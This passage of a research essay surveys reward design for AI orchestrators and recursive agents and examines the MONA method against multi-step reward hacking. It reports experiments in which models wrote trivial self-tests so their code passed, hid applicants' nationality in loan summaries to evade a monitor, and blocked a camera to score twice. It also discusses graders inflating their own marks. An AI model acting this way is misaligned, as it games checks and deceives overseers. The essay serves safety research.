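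Freezing the subagents gives the safety claim some support, even though the Kimi Team did it for other reasons. PARL doesn't reward a subagent for the success of the finished review, so this training doesn't encourage it to slant its report. But a subagent's weights come from earlier training, which may have given it habits of its own. The orchestrator can also influence the subagent's behaviour through the system prompt and the task. If leading instructions produced reviews that scored better, training would encourage the orchestrator to write them, without changing the subagent. The Kimi Team don't report testing for this.

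The orchestrator and subagents don't share one changing set of weights during PARL, but the Kimi Team describe the subagents they tested as based on K2.5, so they probably still share blind spots with the orchestrator. The separation can also end after training. If a company runs the finished model in every role, the subagents inherit whatever the orchestrator learned. When developers train the orchestrator and subagents together, as with the recursive agents in the next section, there is no separation even during training.

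### Rewarding plans more directly

PARL gives every choice in a run the same credit for the final result. In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to assign credit to individual choices. Their orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, writes a plan for reaching it, hands the subtasks to frozen subagents and uses the results to set the next goal. During training, they return to the point where a goal or plan was chosen, try alternatives and compare the outcomes.

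A plan earns a higher reward when more of the runs that follow it succeed, with an allowance for luck. One success in one run earns 0.83, while four successes in four runs earn more than 0.99. A separate reward compares the resources each choice uses with those its alternatives would use, so it counts work that PARL's critical steps leave out.

Liu and colleagues also reward plans for being complete. A plan gets 1 if it has all the required fields, assigns every subtask to an available subagent, contains no circular dependencies and runs through to a result. Otherwise it gets 0. This catches broken plans, but a bad plan can still get 1, such as one for the iron review that tells a subagent to "collect what we need for the next stage". The orchestrator's instructions call for goals that someone could verify independently, but the completeness reward doesn't check whether the goals meet that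 standard.

The resulting orchestrator beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven sets of tasks. It also worked with subagents that Liu and colleagues added only after training, which further supports Drexler's claim about separate components.

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, separate planning from routing, the choice of which worker gets each subtask. One model writes the plan and then, in the same turn, assigns each subtask to a worker. If h is what the model has seen so far and p₁ to p_K are the assignments, the probability of the whole turn is

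π(plan | h) × π(p₁ | h, plan) × … × π(p_K | h, plan, p₁, …, p_K₋₁).

A person can therefore inspect the plan and the assignments separately, although one network produces both and is trained with one reward. Each assignment pairs a worker with an operation, such as retrieving documents or running code, and the pair must come from a fixed list. This design is closer to Drexler's bounded services than Agent Swarm is, because Agent Swarm's orchestrator can write almost any role for a subagent.

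The model first imitated 61,201 successful runs by a stronger orchestrator, then learned from results on harder questions while the workers stayed frozen. A correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on its cost. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, for a plan and assignments in the right format, so that the model can still learn something from failed runs. As in E³-Orch, this format reward goes to plans that a program can carry out, whether or not a person could check the pieces. Cui and colleagues report an average score of 77% on 13 sets of tasks, about 16% better than the strongest competing system, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question.

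## Recursive agents, where one policy splits, solves and grades the work

The Kimi Team froze K2.5's subagents partly because it is hard to tell which of them deserve credit when every part learns at once. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train all the parts together and deal with the credit problem by scoring each agent on its own subtask. Their method, *Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO), trains a single policy to do every job. The policy can work on a task directly or start fresh copies of itself on parts of the task, and those copies can start copies of their own.

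The copies form a tree. The copy that received the original task is the root, the copies it starts are its children, and copies that start no others are leaves. Each copy writes Python code and can call a function that starts a subagent, as in the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues. They trained only the top-level steps, by imitation, whereas RAO uses reinforcement learning to train every copy at every depth.

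### How a copy earns its reward

RAO gives each copy the reward

R = s + λ × (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n,

where s is the copy's success on its own task, from 0 to 1, s₁ to sₙ are the successes of its n children, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. A copy with no children earns s alone. Grandchildren don't count towards the bonus.

The bonus uses the subagents' average success because a total is easy to exploit. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful subagents, the policy launched more and more of them on easy, unnecessary jobs, much like the spurious parallelism that worried the Kimi Team. After 40 training steps, its success rate fell sharply. An average gives the policy no reason to launch extra subagents, though it can still get more reward by giving them easy work. Gandhi and colleagues left the bonus out on two of their three main benchmarks because the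 untrained model already delegated some work.

Training also requires a way to tell whether a reward is better than usual. For each task, the policy produces several separate trees, and RAO subtracts the average reward at the roots of the other trees from each copy's reward. Comparing a subagent with others that had the same subtask would be more precise, but the policy invents its subtasks, so the other trees rarely contain a match. Gandhi and colleagues prove that the cruder comparison adds no bias, because the other trees are generated independently and their average can't depend on anything this copy did.

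Suppose λ is 0.4 and the policy attempts the iron review four times. In three attempts the root starts three subagents, and in the fourth it works alone. The last three columns show each copy's reward after the subtraction. Training makes a copy's choices more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

| Attempt | Review succeeds? | Subagents that succeed | Root's reward | Average of the other roots | Root | Successful subagent | Failed subagent |
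|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 of 3 | 1.27 | 0.51 | +0.76 | +0.49 | −0.51 |
| 2 | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1.40 | 0.47 | +0.93 | +0.53 | none |
| 3 | No | 1 of 3 | 0.13 | 0.89 | −0.76 | +0.11 | −0.89 |
| 4 | No | none started | 0 | 0.93 | −0.93 | none | none |

In attempt 1, the root earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.27. The subagent that misread its trial gets −0.51, even though the review was correct. In attempt 3, the review failed, but the subagent that read its trial correctly gets +0.11. If every copy had received the root's result, both signs would flip.

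Subagents usually outnumber roots, so they could dominate the training. RAO therefore multiplies the contribution of each copy at depth d by

w = N / ((D + 1) × N_d),

where N is the number of copies in the batch, N_d is the number at that depth, and D is the greatest depth, counting the root as 0. The example has 4 roots and 9 subagents. Each root gets a weight of 13 / (2 × 4) = 1.63 and each subagent 13 / (2 × 9) = 0.72, so both levels have the same total weight of 6.5.

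### Three benchmarks

Gandhi and colleagues compared RAO with reinforcement learning on a single agent that couldn't delegate. In TextCraft-Synth, which they built, an agent has to craft an item whose ingredients may themselves need crafting. Oolong-Real consists of questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive of research questions that require a chain of web searches, each depending on the results of the last.

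| | TextCraft-Synth, short context | TextCraft-Synth, long context | Oolong-Real | DeepDive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Qwen3-4B |
| Context in training (tokens) | 8,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Context in testing (tokens) | 8,000 | 256,000 | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Greatest depth allowed | 6 in training, 12 in testing | 6 in training, 12 in testing | 2 | 4 |
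| Single agent | 24% | 73% | 0.203 | 24% |
| Recursive agent | 95% | 96% | 0.320 | 40% |

The Oolong-Real scores are averages out of 1, with partial credit for some answers. The other scores are success rates.

The strongest result is on the hard crafting tasks. Both agents trained only on medium tasks, with recipes four to six levels deep, and then faced recipes of seven to nine levels. With 256,000 tokens of context, enough for any of these tasks, the single agent solved 20% of the hard ones and the recursive agent solved 88%. Extra context can't explain this gap, though it could explain much of the K2.5 swarm's advantage on BrowseComp. Extra attempts can't explain it either, because the single agent reached only 48% when Gandhi and colleagues gave it 25 tries at each hard task and counted any success.

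Crafting suits recursion unusually well, though. A recipe lists the ingredients an item needs, so the environment almost splits the task for the agent. The recursive agent is also told that delegating intermediate ingredients is "highly recommended". It's impressive that a small model learned to use this structure so reliably, but it had much less to work out than someone dividing up a literature review.

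The other results are more mixed. DeepDive's test had only 50 questions, so the gain from 24% to 40% was from 12 correct answers to 20. On questions that both agents solved, the recursive agent took 18 times as long as the single agent and used about 28 times as many tokens. Only 1.6% of its subagents ran at the same time as others, because most searches had to wait for earlier ones. In the crafting game, 84% ran concurrently, and the recursive agent finished hard tasks 2.5 times faster than the single agent, though it took 2.8 times as many steps.

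On Oolong-Real, the single agent's context was too small during training to hold a whole transcript. The agent learned to search for keywords, which was fast but inaccurate, while the recursive agent learned to read the text by dividing it among subagents. Gandhi and colleagues also tried the easier task of finding one relevant email in an inbox. The recursive agent learned faster at first, but both ended up performing equally well.

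RAO's reward doesn't penalize steps or tokens. The pressure to economize that Drexler counted on therefore comes only from limits on each agent's steps and depth and, on DeepDive, from a judge that marks down wasteful delegation.

### What counts as a subagent's success

Gandhi and colleagues allow three sources for s in the reward. The symbol doesn't show which one is used, but the choice matters a great deal for the safety claim.

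In the crafting game, a program can check a subagent's work. The parent asks for certain items in certain quantities, and the subagent succeeds if it makes them. It gets no extra reward if the items are useful to the parent.

Most subtasks on the other two benchmarks have no such check, so GPT-5-mini judges them, and its instructions cover a subagent's method as well as its answer. On Oolong-Real, the judge must fail a subagent that relied on matching strings of text, because that method is unreliable even when it happens to work. On DeepDive, the judge must consider how a subagent delegated, rewarding subtasks that are "concrete, non-overlapping" and useful, and failing a subagent that repeatedly passes nearly its whole goal to another copy.

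This is a form of process supervision in which a language model replaces Ought's human judges and applies standards that the researchers wrote. It gives human judgement some influence over how the policy splits its work. But the judge has no reference answer for a subtask the policy has just invented. It may miss the kind of mistake that Ought's film judges missed when they found a false claim convincing because they saw too little of the review.

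If nobody can check or judge the subtasks, RAO can reward every copy based on the root's success. A subagent that reads one iron trial then gets its reward when the finished review is right, even if it misread the trial. Sharing rewards like this is common. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists several systems that give all their agents the same reward.

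Gandhi and colleagues tested root-only rewards on medium crafting tasks. After 100 training steps, the policy trained this way solved 79% of the test tasks, compared with 89% when subagents had their own rewards. So local rewards help, but training still works reasonably well without them. A developer who can't check subtasks may therefore be tempted to reward subagents for the root's result, which gives them a stake in the overall goal.

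### A policy that writes its own marking criteria

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections to RAO. Grading each subagent only as pass or fail is coarse, using a judge throughout a large tree takes a lot of compute, and checking whether a subagent solved its subtask doesn't show whether the subtask was worth creating. The paper's method, SERA, trains a single policy to split tasks, solve them and grade the results.

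Before a child starts, its parent writes a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The parent can't change them afterwards, so it can't fit them to whatever the child produces. When the child finishes, another copy of the policy scores its work on each criterion from 0 to 1. The child's reward is

s = g × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ),

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, cⱼ is the score on it, and g is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 otherwise.

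For a subagent reading an iron trial, the parent might give a weight of 0.5 to saying how the trial assigned its patients, 0.3 to reporting the size of the effect with its uncertainty, and 0.2 to describing the patients. A subagent that does all of the first, half of the second and none of the third earns 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. The root agent still earns its reward from the environment.

SERA rewards the split separately. When the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves beneath it. In a successful tree with eight leaves, a delegation with six leaves beneath it earns 0.75 and one with two earns 0.25. If the task fails, every delegation earns zero. Lyu and colleagues intend this to favour delegations that carry a large part of the work over trivial ones.

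The number of leaves is a poor guide to whether a split is sensible. If a root passes its entire task to one child, which solves it alone, the tree has a single leaf. That delegation covers all the leaves and earns the maximum reward of 1, while each delegation in a useful split into four equal parts earns 0.25. DeepDive's judge would have failed a subagent that kept passing its task along like this. The effect of this flaw on SERA is probably limited, because only 2 of every 20 training updates use the leaf reward and 16 reward the work itself.

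Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which the copies share one kitchen and may have to compete for a knife or stove. These are the success rates:

| | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Can delegate, untrained | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| One agent, best training method | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
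| SERA without training the criteria or rewarding the split | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| SERA without rewarding the split | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| SERA | 74.3% | 65.1% |

RAO's crafting score isn't comparable with the earlier 96%, because this test includes an extra level of difficulty and allows only three levels of recursion.

The Kimi Team's results did not show how much an orchestrator gains from training and how much from having tools for delegation. For this small model, the tools alone added 3 or 4 percentage points, and training with RAO added another 43 in the crafting game and 35 in the kitchen.

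SERA beat RAO by 5.4 points in the crafting game and 13.1 in the kitchen game. Training the policy to write better criteria accounted for most of the improvement in the kitchen game. The reward for splitting added nearly 5 points there but slightly lowered the crafting score. SERA made about a quarter as many calls to an outside judge in the kitchen game.

### When the worker and the grader share weights

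Lyu and colleagues warn that if training rewarded the grading criteria based on the task's success, the criteria and the solutions could adapt to each other, so that scores rose without the work improving. Drexler's premise that critics remain independent would then fail.

Their remedy ties the criteria to an outside check. At a point where the policy delegates, they copy the state of the game and have the policy attempt the same subtask eight times. A program decides which attempts succeeded in the crafting game, and a separate language model decides in the kitchen. For every successful attempt i and failed attempt j, the training penalty is

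max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores under the parent's criteria and δ is the gap the researchers want between them. With δ at 0.1, a success that scores 0.65 and a failure that scores 0.60 incur a penalty of 0.05. The penalty disappears once the success is at least 0.1 ahead. This training adjusts only how the policy writes criteria.

One experiment by Lyu and colleagues supports anchoring criteria to real outcomes. When they added a reward for criteria that spread the scores out, regardless of which attempts had succeeded, success in the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%.

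The anchor still leaves some room for inflated scores. The penalty depends on the difference between two scores, so it stays the same if both rise by 0.2. But when SERA trains subagents on their scores, it compares those scores with the success of other roots, so a general rise would make mediocre work look better than average. SERA doesn't directly reward the policy for writing lenient criteria, but the ranking penalty wouldn't correct them either. A subagent could also learn to produce work that a grader with the same weights would overrate, at least until the outside check found a failure scored above a success.

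Inflated marks can't explain SERA's reported gains, because a program checked whether each whole task succeeded. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might still game its own grades, and they don't know how well the method would work with fewer or less reliable checks. They tested one small model in two artificial settings. A long literature review would have far fewer subtasks whose outcomes anyone could verify.

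Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, use a stricter remedy. Their system has one agent and no tree. The researchers list the skills a task needs, and the policy grades its own run on each skill from 1 to 5. These grades only divide up a reward R that the environment has already fixed. The share for skill k is

R × (gₖ − 1) / Σⱼ (gⱼ − 1),

where gₖ is the grade for that skill. If R is 0.4 and the grades are 5 and 3, the shares are 0.27 and 0.13. If the policy gives itself 5 for both, the shares become 0.2 and 0.2, and the total is still 0.4.

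Generous grading therefore can't create reward, though inaccurate grading can assign it to the wrong skill. When a run earns zero, any good work within it also goes unrewarded, whereas RAO and SERA can still reward a subagent that did well in a failed tree. Terzolo and colleagues improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 11.5 points in a game of science experiments and 9.8 in a navigation game, but found no clear gain on two question-answering and research benchmarks.

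### The same tree as HCH, with a different target

A recursive agent closely resembles HCH, Christiano's tree of people who answer questions by consulting copies of themselves. In both, every copy can split a question, pass on the parts and combine the answers. The two differ in what the copies are and why they answer as they do.

| | HCH | A tree trained with RAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what answers | A person | The trained policy |
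| Reason for choosing a split | The person would choose it | Similar splits led to success in training |
| Standard for an answer | What the person would say with the same help | Success according to a program, a judge or the root's result |
| What the copies share | One person's knowledge and values | One set of weights |
| Depth | Unlimited | A fixed limit, from 2 to 12 levels in the tests |

The second and third rows matter most. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* explains that a model trained to imitate a person who can consult the model would approach HCH, given unlimited data and a perfect learner. HCH is a tree containing only people, so there is some hope that all the optimisation in it comes from people too. If the model is instead rewarded for the person's approval, the limit is a tree with approval-seeking models throughout, and each of them might produce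 ideas that sound convincing but are wrong.

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano describes a similar alternative called max-HCH, in which a reinforcement learner tries to maximise the evaluation of a person who can consult max-HCH. His intuition was that max-HCH would probably be as capable as the learning method behind it, while the version based on predicting people probably wouldn't. He was unsure whether either would keep reflecting the person's judgement, and thought a more cautious person would make the system safer but less capable.

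RAO involves people less than max-HCH does. In the crafting game, a program counts the items, and no person consults the tree and evaluates its answer. This is harmless when the count captures everything people want. In the iron review, people care about both the verdict and how the policy weighs the evidence, and the policy would learn to weigh it the way they want only if a judge rewarded that.

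A reader asked Christiano what HCH could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think. He guessed that this was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, provided people could also pass around references to material. He added that most people were less optimistic. That tree would contain more than a billion people. RAO's trees also reached ten levels in the crafting game, but this is weak evidence about Christiano's guess because a crafting recipe already lists the pieces, unlike a theory of gravity.

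Another reader pointed out that HCH might never produce an answer if each person passed the question on. It might also settle on a strange "universal answer" that persuades everyone who reads it to repeat it. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition if the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. RAO's depth limit prevents endless recursion, but copies could still pass a persuasive wrong answer up the tree. Whether training discourages this depends on how well it grades each copy.

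### Does joint training turn the tree into one agent?

One simple argument is that joint training destroys the separation CAIS relied on. Every copy has the same weights, so whatever the root learns, the subagents learn too. Training also favours splits that make the whole task succeed, so the policy learns to choose subtasks for the sake of a distant result, which is what it means to be goal-directed. If the same goal-directed policy occupies every position in the tree, then the tree is one agent passing messages to itself rather than a set of separate services.

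Some researchers do design systems for this kind of unity. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains one policy as both planner and worker, with different instructions for each role, so that training can optimise "the global objective" across the roles.

Agents can be trained on a common objective without sharing weights. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), each agent has its own trainable parameters, and all of them receive the same reward for the final answer. Conversely, one network can do unrelated jobs in separate calls without a common aim. Shared weights make coordination easier, because a copy may be able to infer its parent's goal from how the subtask is worded, but they don't show that the copy has learned to pursue that goal.

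The reward therefore matters more than the weights. The argument is largely right about the root, which may take many steps before it gets an answer. RAO reinforces those steps when they lead to success, so it trains the root to act for the sake of the final result. The same applies to a subagent within its own subtask, particularly if it delegates further. Drexler accepted that a service could plan towards a bounded result in this way.

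It is harder to tell whether a subagent learns to serve the parent task's goal. When RAO checks each subtask independently, it gives the subagent no direct reason to do so. In attempt 1 of the iron example, the failed subagent lost reward even though the review succeeded, so misreading a trial in a way that happened to help the verdict wouldn't be rewarded. If every copy is instead rewarded for the root's result, training favours slanted reports whenever they improve the final score, and the argument for a single agent becomes much stronger.

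SERA falls in between. A subagent is rewarded for meeting criteria that its parent wrote, and the parent's own reward depends on the larger task. An orchestrator that has already settled on an answer could ask a subagent for evidence that iron supplements help, and write criteria that mostly reward finding some. The outside check would test whether the subagent did what its parent asked, but not whether the request was fair. Local rewards keep a subagent focused on its subtask, but the parent can still use that subtask to steer it towards the larger goal.

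Another reply to the argument is that the episodes are short. The recursive agent took an average of 73 seconds on the hard crafting tasks that both agents solved, and it carries no memory into the next task. That leaves little time to gather resources, and RAO gives no reward for what happens afterwards. This reply applies much less to a research programme that runs for months.

Limits on depth and on steps per copy restrict the size of the whole tree less than they seem to. In the crafting and research experiments, each copy could take up to 25 steps during training. If each copy launched just one subagent per step, a tree six levels deep would have 25⁶, or about 244 million, copies at the bottom. Preventing this requires a limit on the total number of copies too. When Gandhi and colleagues raised the depth limit for testing, the policy also went deeper than its training had allowed.

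Perhaps the best remaining safeguard is that parents state subtasks in words, or as plain lists of items in the crafting game. People can read these, and DeepDive's judge shows that a developer can penalise a poor split directly. But joint training weakens one reason to expect the words to keep their ordinary meaning. K2.5's orchestrator had to write instructions that a frozen subagent could follow. In RAO, the writer and the reader change together, so they could in principle develop habits that work only with each other.

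Benchmark scores can't show whether the tree has become one agent. A set of well-behaved specialists and a single policy pursuing one goal through many copies could both score 96% in a crafting game. Swapping in subagents that hadn't trained with the root would be more informative. Researchers could also give a subagent the same iron trial under parents that favour different conclusions, and compare its reports. If the reports changed with the parent's preferred conclusion even when the written subtask didn't call for it, that would be fairly good evidence that the subagent had learned to serve the larger goal.

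Developers could also change the incentive. RAO rewards every step a copy takes based on the eventual success of that copy's task, while MONA limits the reward to the step itself, which removes the reason to plan for later results.

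## MONA, where no step is rewarded for its later results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a training method that never rewards a step for its later results. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is myopic, or short-sighted, because training optimises one step at a time. Any foresight has to come from an overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, who judges how useful each step looks for the rest of the job. The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, had summarised Drexler's report six years earlier.

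MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. It is multi-step when the high score depends on at least two steps together, none of which would be enough alone. Splitting work into subtasks creates many opportunities for this, because one subtask often supplies the material, or even the marking criteria, for the next.

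### The two objectives

| | What training tries to maximise when the agent takes action aᵢ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …] |
| MONA | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, r is the reward for a step's immediate result, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. E is an average over the ways the run might continue. A is the overseer's approval, which can come from a person's rating, a model's rating or a hand-written rule, but must not depend on what the action led to.

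Farquhar and colleagues make a small change to the training code. After the agent finishes its run, they split the record into single steps and apply the usual update to each step as if it were a complete run.

Suppose a model does the iron review in two steps. It first writes a checklist that a good review should satisfy, and an overseer rates the checklist. It then writes the review, and its reward is the share of checklist items the review satisfies. The model could write a thorough checklist or one that almost any review would pass.

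| | Overseer's rating of the checklist | Review's score against it | Credit to the checklist, ordinary training | Credit to the checklist, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checklist | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

With γ at 1, ordinary training favours the easy checklist, which loses 0.2 immediately and gains 0.4 later. Under MONA, the later gain isn't credited to the checklist step, so training favours the thorough checklist. The overseer only needs to like the easy checklist a little less, even without realising it is a trick. The MONA model gets a lower total, 1.4 instead of 1.6, so a developer who looks only at the measured score will think it is worse.

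### Tests that the model writes for itself

In their main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used programming in much the same way. Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Another copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but wasn't told to check whether they covered the problem. The experiment imitates a future in which people can't fully evaluate an AI system's work and rely on the system for part of the evaluation.

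The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and measured real performance with their own tests. They trained the model ten times with each method. The methods used the same ratings and rewards, and differed only in whether the program's reward also counted towards the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was cheating heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. The cheating program was also eight characters shorter, which reduced its length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary model settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests and lower on the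 researchers' tests.

The slide began before it was visible in the training curves. In one problem, the task was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. Between 300 and 400 steps into training, the ordinary model was testing only single words and the empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences and single letters. Someone checking the ordinary model's tests one at a time would have found little wrong with most of them, because the problem was the cases the set left out. Ought's film judges also kept missing omissions.

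This experiment is also relevant to process supervision, because the ordinary model cheated even though it received a grade for its tests as a separate step. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, says in an interview with Filan (2025) that "process supervision" once meant something close to MONA for some researchers. It now usually means grading the steps and still training on the sum of the grades. That version rewards a step both for looking good and for setting up a high score later.

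Filan asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct and should get full marks. Lindner answered that MONA puts no pressure on the model to move towards trivial tests, even if they score equally well, and that the model didn't tend to write them at the start. He also suspected that the rating model gave varied tests higher ratings, although it hadn't been told to. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone, so MONA's success here may owe a good deal to a helpful bias in the overseer. Lindner thinks such a bias is realistic, because a person who can't assess a set of tests properly would still find ten identical ones odd.

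The setup was also artificial in that the researchers told Gemini to act as a "bad programmer", because it already had so much training on code that further training would hardly have improved it. They acknowledge that the instruction probably affected what it tried and learned.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step. The model sometimes wrote programs that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. The length penalty discourages such programs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these tricks are usually easier to detect and fix than a plan spread over several steps.

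### A summary with something hidden in it

The second MONA experiment also has one step prepare material for another. Gemini read an invented loan application and summarised the relevant facts. It then used only that summary to decide whether to accept the application. A monitoring model penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary.

The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

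0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Ordinary training produced a model that scored well above this, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. The summaries encoded the applicant's nationality in a hidden form. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at about 0.4.

The monitor's penalty may not be why the model hid the information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the result was much the same. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. If so, removing the monitor's score from the reward wouldn't have been enough to prevent the hidden content.

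Farquhar and colleagues also gave the summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with those of the trained model. Early in ordinary training, the trained model had only a small advantage, so the hidden content worked even on a reader that had never trained with the writer. As the two steps adapted to each other, the advantage grew, partly because the frozen copy got worse at using the summaries. This is a small example of the private habits that parents and subagents could develop when they are trained together in a recursive agent.

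### When the overseer looks at results

The rule that approval can't depend on outcomes is easy to break by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tried an apparently sensible way to rate summaries, in which a frozen model made the loan decision from each summary and the resulting score served as the approval. The hidden use of nationality came back, because the summary step could still learn to influence the frozen model even though the frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate.

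Kimi K2.5's orchestrator could learn to influence its frozen subagents in the same way, through the wording of its instructions. E³-Orch goes further by scoring a plan on the success of the runs that follow it, a kind of approval that MONA rules out.

Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval roughly by safety. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the job themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts whether the step will be useful to the agent, which is what the ratings in the main experiments were meant to represent. An overseer can also ask a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, predict a high score and bid accordingly. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it. If the overseer plays out the whole job and rewards each step for the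 actual result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Filan raised a related objection from Richard Ngo, who had argued in 2020 that an overseer's imagination can be hacked too. Someone who reads the first paragraph of a book may picture a best-seller and approve, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda. The danger arises when the overseer foresees a high score but not the objectionable way of getting it. MONA is safe if the overseer foresees both, or can't foresee the score. Lindner thought the dangerous combination would be uncommon when a person is thinking a plan through, though he accepted that a prediction market could produce it.

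This problem may be more common with orchestrators. Filan's example was an AI system that sets up another optimiser, which could be a program, a company or another person. The overseer approves because the specification describes something desirable, without knowing how the optimiser will meet it. Lindner agreed that this amounts to rewarding the outcome early. Starting a capable subagent is very close to this case. "Find out whether iron supplements help patients like this one" is an excellent instruction, but whether the overseer should approve it depends on how the subagent will carry it out.

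### Longer jobs and imperfect overseers

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward counted in training. With short horizons the agent behaved as intended, while with long ones it learned to block the camera. If the overseer's judgement was very noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to learn the task at all. MONA also stopped an agent that cheated every time at the start of training, so it can remove the habit as well as keep a model from discovering the trick.

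Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to this grid. In the original team's released data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time by the end of ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed these figures from the data without repeating the full training.

Heath's new work replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best of these agents never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the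 original, and most settings had only one run. We can't tell from this whether a learned overseer would preserve MONA's safety once the agent became competent.

### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA gives no credit for a step whose value becomes clear only later. In the iron review, a good researcher might spend an hour on trials of a different supplement because they explain a quirk in how laboratories measure iron. An overseer who doesn't see the connection will rate that hour poorly, and training won't correct the rating even if the hour turns out to rescue the review.

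In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was weaker than it looks, because commentators at the time found the move strange but didn't dismiss it. Some of the openings that Go programs invented would be better examples, because their purpose becomes clear only after about ten more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as the approval, and measuring how much better than the amateur it could become. This would be a far better test of how much MONA limits performance than the existing experiments.

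Suppose the approval for a step is the score an expert could expect after taking over from that point. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent then scores at least as well as the expert. The agent picks the best next step on the assumption that the expert will continue, and doing this at every step can't make the total worse. If the approval were based on a perfect player instead, MONA would match the best possible score. But the theorem is about the measured score, so if the measure is flawed, approval that predicts it perfectly will also reward cheating.

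Lindner is optimistic because people recognise good ideas more easily than they come up with them. He often reads research proposals that he finds excellent and wouldn't have thought of. An agent trained on his judgement could become a better researcher than he is, though probably not as good as one trained on a flawless measure of results. The agent can also explain a surprising step before the overseer rates it. This saves some good ideas that the overseer might otherwise have rated poorly, but it also gives the agent a reason to write persuasive explanations.

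Developers can trade some of this safety for performance by letting training look a few steps ahead, or by making each step longer. Lindner suggests that an agent with a day-long research task might work for an hour before someone judges its approach. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward. They expected such corrections to stop working as systems improved.

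### Would it work for an orchestrator?

Neither the MONA paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, nor Heath's extension tests a trained orchestrator. Moonshot, Gandhi and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues all pass later rewards back to earlier choices in some form. The case for using MONA on orchestrators therefore rests on results from two-step tasks and a grid environment.

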